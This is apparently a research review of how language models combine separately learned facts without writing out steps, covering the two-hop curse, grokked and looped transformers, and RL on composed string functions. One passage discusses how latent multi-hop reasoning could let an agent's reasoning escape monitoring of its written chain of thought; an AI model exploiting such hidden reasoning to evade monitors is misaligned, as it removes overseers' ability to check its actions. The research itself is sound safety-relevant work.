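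| Model | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0 of 17 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3 of 25 | 12% |
| DeepHermes-3 | 9 of 19 | 47% |

The samples are so small that even with no failures in 17 questions, Qwen3-8B's true failure rate could be as high as 16%. The questions have only two possible answers, and DeepHermes-3 did about as well as it would have by guessing. Yu, Xing and colleagues link the differences to training. They classify Qwen3-8B as a product of reinforcement learning on checked answers, and DeepHermes-3 as a product of imitating written reasoning. But according to the Qwen3 technical report, the smaller Qwen3 models learned mainly from the outputs of larger ones. DeepHermes-3 also has a different base model, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method.

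These questions also differ somewhat from the Kahlo question. A model can look up the dates of the telephone and the aeroplane in either order, or both at once, and then compare them. But it must connect Kahlo to Mexico before it can look up Mexico's calling code. Success at comparing two dates is therefore weak evidence that a model can use the answer to one step to complete the next.

Questions that required more facts were much harder. When questions required six facts, every model that Yu, Xing and colleagues could test failed on at least two-thirds of them. The form of the question also mattered. Among questions that required four facts, Qwen3-8B failed on 38.5% when it had to step forward through a sequence of events and on 92.9% when it had to rank them.

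### How large the gap is now

Nobody seems to have published the gap, as Press and colleagues define it, for the strongest models of late 2026. Related measurements from this year show that it can still be very large when models answer without writing out the steps. Failure rates range from zero to 100%, depending on the model and the question, so no single figure is meaningful. The gap is much smaller when models write out the steps. In Yu, Xing and colleagues' tests, chain of thought reduced failures by a factor of three to five.

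The evidence on stronger models that write out their steps is less direct. The best models lost only four to six points on Skill²-Bench, which suggests that the remaining gap is modest, but that benchmark does not test whether a model can do each step separately.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested large open models, without written steps, on 637 questions. Each question required a model to recall a name and then pick out one of its letters, such as the final letter of Haryana's capital city. DeepSeek V3 answered 61% correctly and Kimi K2 answered 69%. Their error rates don't measure the compositionality gap, because the models may not have known some of the names or may have been unable to pick out the right letter. Neither model is among the newest.

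Accuracy rose to 70% for DeepSeek V3 and 75% for Kimi K2 when the prompt included meaningless *filler tokens*, such as dots, between the question and the answer. The dots contain no information about the capital, but the network does some computation at each one, which gives it more opportunity to combine facts internally. A test without written steps can therefore understate what a model can do when it has extra tokens to process.

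Brauer and colleagues also examined DeepSeek V3's internal state as it added two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. When the model got the sum wrong, they could usually still detect both numbers at the filler tokens, but not the sum. In these cases, the model had retrieved the numbers but failed to add them.

In an informal test in September 2026, Rohan Subramani wrote 24 multi-hop questions and told two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, to answer them immediately. OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning in any of the 540 runs per model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

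Four of the questions form a progression. Each asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A certain city's airport is named after the inventor, and the questions differ only in how they identify the city.

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% | 20 |
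| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, but with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra can surely recall where Einstein was born, but adding that one fact reduced its accuracy from 62% to 20%. A gap similar to the one Press and colleagues found in GPT-3 therefore remains in a much stronger model, but it appears in longer chains. The easiest of these questions requires more than two hops, and Astra answered it correctly every time.

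Subramani chose these examples because they were instructive, so they do not show Astra's average accuracy. Repeated runs of one question are also weak evidence about other questions. But he made up many of the questions himself, so Astra is unlikely to have memorized the answers. He suspects that the improvement comes from Astra's looped architecture, which passes information through some of the same layers more than once, giving the model several chances to look up a fact. He says OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to the model being more intelligent, but he finds this unsatisfying because it does not identify a mechanism.

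## Teaching a language model new facts and asking it to combine them

When GPT-6 Astra links a city to a chemical element without writing out the steps, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether its training text already connected them. Balesni and colleagues avoided this by making up the facts. They taught models that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked where Russ's spouse was born. No earlier text connects this Russ with Showing, so a model can't have memorized the answer or used a shortcut like the one from Scarlett Johansson to the United States. A model that does better than chance on many such questions must be combining the two facts.

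The dataset has 693 triplets, each with a person, a spouse and the spouse's birth city. The models learned the two facts in each triplet from separate training examples. For 450 triplets, training also included the two-hop question, both with and without the intermediate step in the answer, to give the models practice at combining facts. For the other 243, Balesni and colleagues kept the two-hop question out of training and used it as the test. They wrote each question in 30 ways so that the models would learn the facts and not just particular sentences. This produced 68,580 training examples.

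They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the held-out questions when they first wrote down the spouse's name. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

A model might have partly learned the answers without ever ranking the right city first, so Balesni and colleagues measured the probability that the two open models gave to the right city. It was about the same as the probability they gave to a city taken at random from the other test answers. Training had included 13,500 direct answers to two-hop questions, and each test prompt contained 20 solved examples, so an unfamiliar format can't explain the failure. The first version of the paper, in 2024, called this failure the "two-hop curse", and many later papers use the name.

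### Two attempted repairs

A transformer passes information through its layers in a fixed order. To answer immediately, it has to find Hay before it can look up Hay's birthplace, so the marriage must be stored in an earlier layer than the birthplace. Facts stored in the wrong order could explain only some of the failures, because random placement would put about half of the pairs in the right order and give an accuracy of around 50%.

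Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 in stages to put the facts in the right order across its layers. They trained it first on the marriages, updating only layers 0 to 12, then on the birth cities, updating only layers 12 to 24, and finally on two-hop questions, updating every layer. They ran the whole sequence twice to limit forgetting. The model's direct answers hardly improved, and it became worse at recalling single facts.

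They may have chosen the wrong layers for the birth cities. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, taught new facts to OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers, like Llama 3 8B. They ranked the possible answers by the probability the model gave them, with 0 as the best rank. Without any training, the right answer had an average rank of about 9.5. When only the first 24 layers could change, the model learned the new facts but could hardly use them as the second step of a question, and the average rank was 6.6. When only the last eight could change, it was 0.5. If Llama 3 works similarly, layers 12 to 24 were a poor place for the birth cities, and the failed repair is weak evidence that the order of storage doesn't matter.

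The second repair addressed a weakness of ordinary training, which rewards the right final answer however the model reaches it. A model that memorizes "Russ's spouse was born in Showing" scores as well as one that first identifies the spouse as Hay. Balesni and colleagues therefore added a training goal for the model's internal state at layer 10, at the end of the phrase that describes the spouse. One version trained this state to predict the name "Hay". The other trained it to resemble the vector that the network uses for "Hay" as an input word.

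The model met these goals on the training questions but not on the held-out ones, so it seems to have memorized which spouse to represent in each training question. The added goals also didn't directly train the model to use the spouse for a second lookup, as Balesni and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a good internal representation of Hay would have been enough.

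### When combining succeeded

Llama 3 could answer some held-out questions directly when both facts about a couple appeared in the same training example, with the marriage first. Extra details about the couple, such as their heights and love of climbing, made little difference. Placing facts about three other couples between the two facts lowered accuracy, and placing facts about ten there reduced it to chance, although the model still gave the correct city a higher probability than a random one.

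Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model learned to link Russ directly to Showing, because the text about Russ now also mentioned Showing. If so, the model used a shortcut, and this result is weaker evidence of latent reasoning than they think.

Llama 3 also had some success without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts, mixed with facts about ten other couples. The model then didn't have to recall either fact. But smaller training runs often fail to produce even this ability. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which the prompt gave three people's birth years, stated that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of one of the others. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Among models with up to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on up to a trillion tokens, only the largest transformers did better,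 at about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

The most informative success came when a model combined a new fact with one it had learned in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues made 17 datasets, each with about 20 facts linking invented people to real things. One fact was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They fine-tuned Llama 3 only on these facts, with no two-hop examples. To answer who created Nadia's favourite language, the model had to combine the new fact with its existing knowledge that Martin Odersky created Scala.

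Across 63 kinds of question, the model got over 99% of the new facts right, about 65% of the old ones and about 20% of the two-hop questions. It would have answered more than three times as many two-hop questions if it had always combined the facts it knew. Some of its correct two-hop answers were probably guesses. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) repeated the experiment and found that Llama 3 8B got 8% of the two-hop questions right before it had learned any of the invented facts, and 17% afterwards. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figure rose only from 9% to 11%.

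The new fact can also be the second step in the reasoning. Feng and colleagues, whose design Balesni and colleagues had adapted, taught OLMo-7B the name of an invented mayor of Tokyo. They then asked for the mayor of the city that contains a certain temple, so the model had to identify the city as Tokyo first. Training on the new facts raised the rank of the right answers to such questions too.

### Why two new facts are harder than one

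These results are puzzling because if fine-tuning stored facts in a form the model couldn't use for reasoning, one new fact should be enough to make it fail.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from the bridge entity's two roles. Hay is the output of the first lookup and the input to the second, and training on separate facts never requires the network to represent Hay the same way in both roles. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) found support for this in small transformers trained from scratch. Models trained only on single facts failed on two-hop questions. Adding training examples that repeated each bridge entity let them solve nearly all questions in the simplest version of the task, though accuracy fell as the number of relations grew.

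Lin and colleagues think that large models learn this link during pretraining, when they learn to copy text. That may help explain why Scala works as a bridge, but Llama 3 can presumably copy the word "Hay" as well. Lin and colleagues also conclude that their models succeeded mainly by forming a direct association between the first and last items, which is closer to a shortcut than two lookups.

Another possible explanation is that a model needs to have seen the bridge entity used in combinations before. Karmim and colleagues pretrained small GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. For some people, the text also included combined facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. The others appeared only in single facts. In the best of nine training conditions, the model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about the first group and 1% of those about the second. It still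 recalled 82% of the single facts about the second group.

All these facts came from pretraining, so fine-tuning cannot be the only cause of the problem. The pretraining text had already combined facts about the people in the first group, so even the 76% may reflect memorized associations, as Karmim and colleagues suspect. But the result for the second group matches the failure on Russ and Hay. No training example had used the spouse as a bridge for the 243 test triplets, whereas ordinary text probably uses Scala as a bridge fairly often.

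An experiment by Feng and colleagues fits this explanation. They invented a rule by which "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger", with a different animal for each of 20 cities. Models trained on 80 such facts and their implications could apply the rule to 20 new people, whose cities had all appeared in training. Models did much worse on the new people when they were trained on all the implications before the facts, even though they had learned the same material. Feng and colleagues infer that a model learns to use stored facts when it is trained on the implications of facts it has already learned.

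Answering two-hop questions directly may also require more storage. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) compares how much information transformers can learn with their estimated capacity, and finds some evidence that they memorize facts twice to answer such questions. This is consistent with the finding that facts in early layers serve as first steps and facts in late layers as second steps. A model would probably not store a second copy of Hay's birthplace if no training question used it as a second step.

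Shi attributes the problem to storage rather than reasoning, arguing that fine-tuning stores a new fact in a form the model can state but not use. Shi's method adds a training goal that makes a phrase such as "Nadia's favourite language" produce the same internal state as the word "Scala" does in a neutral sentence. The table shows direct answers to two-hop questions that combine a new fact with an old one. For the two training goals that Balesni and colleagues had tried, it gives results from the better of two settings.

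| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| With the goal of resembling the input vector | 17% | 11% |
| With the goal of predicting the name | 22% | 20% |
| Shi's method | 49% | 41% |
| Second question alone, with the real item named | 67% | 66% |

The second lookup evidently works much better when the bridge has the right internal form. But the method copies a representation the model already has, and before training the model has no representation of Hay as a person with a birthplace. Shi also tested the models on pairs of made-up facts. They answered 85% to 89% of those questions correctly, but the bridges were real people, places or things they already knew. The results therefore help explain why models combine a new fact with an old one so poorly, but not why they fail completely when the bridge is invented, as Hay is.

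Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) had reached a similar diagnosis in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. They found that a model can store new facts without those facts reaching the layers that could use them, and that moving the internal representation to other layers corrected many failed answers. Their remedy trains the middle layers to resemble later ones. But in Shi's tests on edited facts about real people and places, this method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 23% against 30% on Qwen2.5-7B and 11% against 30% on Llama 3 8B.

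### Misleading successes and failures

Balesni and colleagues warn, based on their own results, that models can pass tests with real facts by memorizing answers or using shortcuts, without combining the facts. They also warn that tests with invented facts can understate what models can do, because frontier models don't acquire most of their knowledge by fine-tuning on a few hundred unconnected facts.

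Safety researchers who saw only the first experiment might have concluded that models can't combine separately learned facts without writing out the steps, and then put too much trust in monitoring written reasoning. Balesni and colleagues recommend a more direct test, in which AI agents attempt harmful tasks while another model monitors what they write. They point out that the facts an agent needs may already be in its prompt, where they are easier to combine.

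Newer models also do much better with real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested combinations that few texts would contain, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 46%, or 60% with filler tokens. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's written reasoning, and so counted any answer that came with it as wrong. Some reasoning may have stayed hidden, but Greenblatt estimated a little under a 10% chance that this had greatly inflated the scores.

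The strongest model Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned was GPT-4o, from 2024, so their experiments can't show whether newer models would still fail to combine two invented facts. Gemini's results don't settle this either, because they involve facts it learned in pretraining.

Artificial experiments can also make models look more capable than they are. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, point out that controlled studies of two-hop reasoning usually train a model to predict only the answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. They designed a transformer that passes the bridge entity back through the network as if it were an input word. When trained on answers alone, two of its three variants solved almost all questions whose bridge entity had never appeared in a two-hop training example. When the model was trained on every token,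 its accuracy on those questions rose and then fell, although it could still recall both facts.

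## A small transformer traced while it answers two-step questions

Balesni and colleagues found that large models do no better than chance at combining two invented facts, even when they can recall each one separately. To find out where the combination fails, several groups have trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts and traced how they process two-step questions layer by layer.

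A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, its internal state, which the layers update one after another. In each layer, a component called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and another component then transforms each token's state separately. Each layer normally has its own weights, so later layers cannot look up a fact that only an earlier layer stores. After the final layer, the network uses the last token's state to predict the next token.

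### Generalization long after memorization

For *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts about them. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all the facts and on 273,600 two-hop questions built from 95% of them. The other 5% appeared in training only as individual facts. The model had to answer every question immediately, without writing down the bridge entity.

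After about 14,000 training steps, the model got over 99% of its training examples right, but its accuracy on new two-hop questions had never exceeded 9.2%. When training continued for about 50 times as long, accuracy on new questions approached 100%. Researchers call this delayed move from memorization to generalization *grokking*. It happened only for questions made from the 95% of facts that had appeared in two-hop training questions. Accuracy on questions made from the other 5% did not improve, even after 2 million steps.

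Wang and colleagues explain the delay by comparing how much the network must store to memorize the answers with how much it must store to work them out. To memorize everything, it must store 40,000 facts and 273,600 answers. To look up one fact and then another, it needs at most two copies of each fact, one in the lower layers and one in the upper, or 80,000 items. Memorization is quicker to learn, but training includes *weight decay*, a pressure towards smaller weights, which favours the solution that stores less. Consistent with this explanation, stronger weight decay made the model generalize sooner.

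Training on more two-hop questions per fact also helped. With 18 per fact instead of 7.2, the model got 96.7% of new questions right before it had finished fitting the training data, so a long delay is not essential to learning composition. Adding entities and facts while keeping the number of questions per fact the same did not have this effect.

The other 5% of facts, like Hay's birthplace, were never used as a second step in training, so nothing pushed the network to store a second copy of them in its upper layers. Wang and colleagues also tested comparisons, such as which of two people is older. Comparisons don't need second copies, because the lower layers can look up both ages at once. On comparisons, the transformer did generalize to facts it had seen only on their own.

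### Four kinds of two-hop question

In Wang and colleagues' composition tests, either both facts had appeared in two-hop training questions or neither had, so the results could not show which of the two lookups was failing. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) added questions where only the first fact or only the second had appeared in two-hop training questions. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zili Zhang and colleagues) used the same four kinds of question, with an eight-layer model and the same numbers of facts and training questions as Wang and colleagues.

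Suppose Mara's teacher is Otto, and Otto's home town is Velm. The model learns both facts and is then tested on a new question, "What is the home town of Mara's teacher?" A fact is *practised* if it was also used in other two-step training questions, and *isolated* if it appeared only by itself. For example, "Otto's home town is Velm" is practised if Otto is also Ines's brother and the training questions included "What is the home town of Ines's brother?"

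| "Mara's teacher is Otto" | "Otto's home town is Velm" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Over 80% |
| Practised | Isolated | Almost 0% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Almost 0% |

Training lasted 3.5 million steps, or about 11 days on four processors. Whenever the second fact was isolated, accuracy stayed near the 0.05% expected from guessing at random among 2,000 entities.

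Ye and colleagues trained the model on two-hop questions in which some facts appeared as the first step but never as the second. The model could still use these facts as first steps, but it failed on every kind of question that needed them as second steps.

An isolated fact can work as a first step because a transformer reads from left to right. Its internal state after reading "Mara's teacher" is the same whether or not "home town" follows, so training on the single fact directly trains the first half of the two-hop question. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, isolated facts worked as first steps when 80% of facts were practised, but not when 50% or 30% were.

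Ye and colleagues call this success illusory because it is a side effect of the shared opening words. That seems too harsh, since the model does answer combinations it has never seen. But their explanation suggests that success in the first position is no reason to expect success in the second.

### Following the question through the layers

Zhang and colleagues first looked for "Otto" inside the network using the *logit lens*. This method applies the network's final output step to a middle layer's state to see which word that state would predict. By layer 5, the state at "teacher" strongly predicted "Otto". In the layers above, the state at "home town" began to predict "Velm". The lower layers therefore seem to do the first lookup and the upper layers the second. Early in training, the model predicted "Velm" before "Otto" had clearly formed, as we would expect if it had memorized the answers.

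Finding the bridge entity in the network's internal states does not prove that the network uses it. In Ye and colleagues' model, the logit lens could already find the bridge entity for practised facts 92% of the time while the model was still memorizing. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested whether the upper layers could use the layer-5 state for Otto regardless of how the question had identified him. They replaced the state for "Mara's teacher" with the state for "Ines's brother", who is also Otto. If the network represents Otto the same way in both cases, it should still answer "Velm".

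Early in training, this replacement usually made the answer wrong. Replacements from practised facts began to work at about the time the model learned to answer new questions that combined two practised facts. Replacements from isolated facts began to work later, when the model also began to answer questions whose first fact was isolated. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the state with random noise, accuracy dropped, so the model was using that state to answer.

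The matching timing suggests that a consistent representation of Otto matters, but having one is not enough. Ye and colleagues found that in larger models and on three-hop questions, the representations became consistent well before the model could answer new questions. The model also has to learn to use the representation of Otto in the next step.

Training on single facts does not teach the upper layers to look up a home town. When the model answers a single-fact question about Otto's home town, its lower layers find "Velm" by layer 5, and the upper layers only convert that state into an output. In the two-hop question, the upper layers receive "Otto" and "home town" and have to look up "Velm".

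Two experiments support this account. In the first, Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the final state from the layer-5 state with a simple linear formula. It worked almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for two-hop questions, where the upper layers still had to combine information. In the second, they blocked attention in three layers at a time, so that the state at "home town" could not draw on the earlier state that represented Otto. For single facts, blocking attention in the lower layers greatly reduced accuracy, while blocking it in layers 6 to 8 had little effect. For two-hop questions, blocking it in the lower layers had almost no effect, but blocking it in layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

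Another possible explanation is that the model finds the bridge entity too late. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) found that an eight-layer transformer recovered the bridge entity only from about layer 7 when both facts were isolated. This delay could contribute to the failure in that case, but it does not explain why Zhang and colleagues' model also failed when the first fact was practised and only the second was isolated.

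### Training the upper layers

If the upper layers cannot look up isolated facts, training them to do so should help. Zhang and colleagues collected the layer-5 states that represented each entity and relation in the two-hop training questions. They then fed the states for "Otto" and "home town" directly into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to produce "Velm". They did this for every isolated fact, without using any new two-hop questions. Between rounds, they returned to ordinary training so that the model would not lose its other abilities.

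Accuracy rose substantially on both kinds of question the model had failed. Zhang and colleagues list extra computation as a drawback, but this stage took less than an hour, after 263 hours of ordinary training. A bigger problem is that the method requires knowing which facts are isolated and which layer contains the bridge entity, and nobody has a list of the isolated facts in a large model's pretraining text.

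This result also fits Wang and colleagues' explanation that the upper layers lack a second copy of each isolated fact, because the extra training may store that copy there. Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation, but add that single-fact training doesn't require the upper layers to store it.

In another version, Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers on all the single facts, using the word vectors normally used at the bottom of the network. Accuracy reached nearly 100% when only the second fact was isolated, but fell from over 80% to about 6% when only the first was. When both were isolated, it was about 4%. The upper layers learned to do lookups, but this disrupted the model's use of isolated first facts. Training the upper and lower halves separately on single facts raised accuracy, but only to 25% when the first fact alone was isolated and 15% when both were.

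### Using the same layers twice

Their other fix is a looped transformer, which sends its internal states through the same layers twice. The model can find Otto on the first pass and look up Otto's home town on the second. Both passes use the same weights, including those that store the home town as a single fact, so the model doesn't need a second copy of that fact.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same four layers twice, which takes as much computation per answer as eight ordinary layers. Training took 87 hours, a third as long as for the ordinary model, but they had kept training that model long after it stopped improving. The table shows the looped models' accuracy on the three kinds of question with at least one isolated fact. "GPT" and "Llama" refer to the design of the small models, which the researchers trained from scratch. The Wikidata facts are real, and the questions are in ordinary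 language.

| Model and data | Only first fact isolated | Only second fact isolated | Both isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, invented facts | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama, invented facts | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT, Wikidata | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama, Wikidata | 98% | 74% | 62% |

Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues give lower figures for the looped GPT model on invented facts, about 80% when only the first fact was isolated and 60% when both were. They do not explain the difference, but model size may be responsible. Looped models with more layers did better, and one with four layers in total reached about 10% when both facts were isolated. Even the higher figures are below the nearly 100% that other researchers achieved on the same kind of data by training models to write down the bridge entity.

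Looping also changed how the network represented the bridge entity. In the ordinary model, the layer-5 state for Otto had almost no similarity to the layer-1 state for the word "Otto" (−0.003, where 1 means identical direction). In the looped model, the similarity was 0.81. The higher similarity makes sense because the looped model must process both states with the same weights.

Other experiments suggest that looping helps. Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that sharing weights between the lower and upper halves of their model let it combine isolated facts, though it learned to do this slowly. Kohli and colleagues found that a four-layer model that ran its layers twice learned to do this after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and one that ran them four times learned after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer model, which does as much computation as the four-layer model that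 ran its layers twice, never learned to do it.

Kohli and colleagues also tested length generalization. A model that ran its layers eight times in training learned chains of up to 16 facts, and could handle chains of up to 24 with more passes through its layers. Too many passes made its answers worse, an effect they call "overthinking". In an earlier version of this test, looped models inferred the answer from the last few relations, which made them seem to solve chains of 80 facts. Kohli and colleagues removed that shortcut by redesigning the facts so that every relation in the chain mattered.

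### When the bridge entity is new to its role

In Zhang and colleagues' data, isolated and practised facts involve the same entities. Otto's home town may be an isolated fact, but Otto has probably been the bridge entity in other training questions. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test with two separate groups of 500 entities. The model learned single facts about both groups, but its two-hop training questions involved only the first.

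An ordinary looped transformer answered 71.1% of new questions about the first group and 8.3% of those about the second. The lower scores may partly reflect less practice, since training included only 2 two-hop questions per fact about the first group, compared with 7.2 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. But the gap between the groups shows that looping alone doesn't ensure a model can use an entity as a bridge for the first time.

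The model had found the right bridge entity in both groups, giving it a probability of almost 100% after the first pass. But its layers had learned to do lookups with an entity's input vector, and the model's internal state for the bridge entity was not very similar to that vector. When Fu and colleagues replaced about half of the state with the input vector of the word it predicted, accuracy rose to nearly 100% for both groups without further training.

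This test resembles Balesni and colleagues' questions about Russ and Hay, since no training question had used Hay as a bridge either. They trained the model to represent Hay with something like its input vector, but this did not help. The difference may be that Llama 3 has no loop. Its later layers have different weights, so a state that resembles an input vector may be of little use there.

Fu and colleagues then built the correction into a new design, DiscoLoop, which adds the input vectors of likely words to the internal state between passes. It scored nearly 100% on both groups, and about 95% on the second group when the facts and questions were in simple English. When they pretrained models with 440 million parameters on ordinary text, DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for an ordinary looped model. The gain is small, and the benchmarks do not specifically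 test whether a model can combine separately learned facts.

### Real language and large models

The Wikidata results are encouraging but don't show that looping would work as well in a large language model. Zhang and colleagues selected an unusually dense set of facts, with 7.2 two-hop questions per fact. They note that the facts behind 2WikiMultiHopQA, a collection of real two-hop questions, supply only about 0.5 questions per fact. They didn't report results for an ordinary transformer on the Wikidata questions, so it's unclear how much of the accuracy came from looping. Some correct answers could be guesses, because a single answer could account for up to a fifth of the questions with a given pair of relations.

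Some evidence comes from larger looped models. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (Mu and Wang, 2026) studied Ouro, a family of pretrained language models that run all their layers four times. The prompt contained facts such as "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue" and asked for the colour in Bob's box. Choosing among four colours, the 1.4-billion-parameter model was right 58% of the time after one pass and 94% after three. The 2.6-billion-parameter model improved from 65% to 99.5%. Both models could answer nearly all the questions that needed only one fact after one pass, so the extra passes mainly helped them combine facts.

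Mu and Wang also moved part of the attention mechanism's state, which determines what the model looks for, from the third pass into the first. This corrected 90% of the first-pass errors that the third pass would have corrected in the smaller model, and 97% in the larger one. On more natural questions, the effect was weaker in the larger model and absent in the smaller one. The prompt contained the facts, so these tests do not show whether looping helps a model combine facts stored in its weights.

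Gemini 3 Pro's success at combining real facts does not contradict the small experiments, because many well-known facts may appear as second steps in ordinary text, and the model may have stored them in several layers. Greenblatt's results for longer chains in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* may also reflect a limit on how many lookups fit into one pass through the network. With filler tokens, Gemini's accuracy fell from 60% on two-hop questions to 34% on three-hop questions and to chance or near it on four-hop questions. If the fourth step had reduced accuracy by the same proportion as the third, accuracy on four-hop questions would have been about 19%.

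Ye and colleagues caution that large models store far richer knowledge than a small transformer trained on invented facts, and probably combine it differently. Looping may explain GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, as Subramani suspects, but the two models may differ in many other ways. A better test would be to train a looped and an ordinary large model on the same text, in which some facts are never used as second steps.

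## Reinforcement learning on composed string functions

In most experiments so far, models learned by imitating text. Developers of reasoning models also use reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model's own successful attempts. Nobody has to write a solution for the model to copy, so RL could in principle teach combinations of skills that no training text contains. But it can only reward what the model produces. Researchers therefore disagree about whether RL teaches new abilities or just makes models use existing ones more often.

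### Pass@k as evidence

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for amplification in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base language models with their RL-trained versions using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. The RL-trained models did better with few attempts, but their lead shrank as k grew. On some problems, only the base model found a correct solution. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models already contained every line of reasoning that the RL-trained models used.

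An invented example shows why they read the shrinking gap this way. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one attempt. After RL, the chance is 60% on 90 of the problems and zero on the other ten. With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 5% and the RL-trained model 54%. With 100 attempts, the base model scores 99% and the RL-trained model 90%. The RL-trained model is far more reliable, but it solves nothing that the base model couldn't. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) likewise found that RL improved the accuracy of two small Qwen models but not their pass@k at large k.

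Pass@k results depend heavily on k, because a language model gives almost every possible answer some probability. Suppose one model has a 0.001% chance of success per attempt and another has 0.1%. With a thousand attempts, their pass rates are 1% and 63%, so the second model appears to have a new ability. With a million attempts, both rates are close to 100% and the apparent difference disappears. Pass@k also means little when answers are easy to guess. If a problem has 11 possible answers, random guessing will find the right one within 32 attempts 95% of the time.

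### Composing string functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that RL can teach new abilities if the training tasks require them. In a blog post, they point out that a program like AlphaZero, which learned Go from scratch, must have acquired its strategies during RL. A language model already has many abilities from pretraining, and RL on tasks it can already do is unlikely to teach it new ones. Yuan and colleagues therefore built a task that a language model could not do before RL.

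The task uses 25 string functions, such as removing the vowels or doubling every letter, each with a meaningless name like func_2. In the first stage, Yuan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the definition of one function at a time and had it work out the output for various strings. They kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of the resulting examples, so that it had to learn what each name meant.

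For the second stage, they split the functions into two groups. They trained the model with one group and tested it on compositions of functions from the other, so it knew each function in the test but had never practised composing any of them. The model could combine the functions one at a time in its written reasoning.

One test problem was to evaluate func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))). The innermost function removes the vowels, which gives "htk". The next doubles every letter, which gives "hhttkk", and the last alternates lower and upper case, which gives "hHtTkK". After the first stage alone, the model only changed the case, answering "hToEk". A model then trained with RL on single functions skipped the doubling and answered "hTk". A model trained with RL on two-function problems got the right answer, although it first doubled the letters of the original string and then corrected itself.

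The table shows accuracy on compositions of the held-out functions.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
| Imitation of its own correct solutions to two-function problems | 15% | 2.6% at most |
| RL on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

RL on two-function problems also raised accuracy on four-function problems from about 1% to about 15%, so what the model learned carried over, imperfectly, to deeper compositions. If each function had an independent 80% chance of success, as the 64% accuracy on two-function problems implies, the model would have solved 51% of three-function problems and 41% of four-function ones. Longer strings may partly explain the shortfall, since several of the functions double or repeat their input.

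Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the answers to three-function problems by type of error. Without RL on compositions, more than half of the answers ignored the composition entirely, and more than a third got the structure of the composition wrong. After RL on two-function problems, no answer ignored the composition, 28% were correct, and 55% had the right structure but got an individual function wrong.

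This is good evidence that RL changed how the model approached the problems, but it is less clear that the approach was new. Llama had surely seen nested function calls in its pretraining text. The first stage then gave it 116,000 examples in which it dealt with one function and stopped, which may have suppressed an ability it already had. The held-out compositions are also not all equally new. Three pairs of functions do the same thing under different names (two repeat a string, for instance), so one function of a pair could be in the practised group and the other in the held-out group. The model would still have had to recall what the unpractised name meant.

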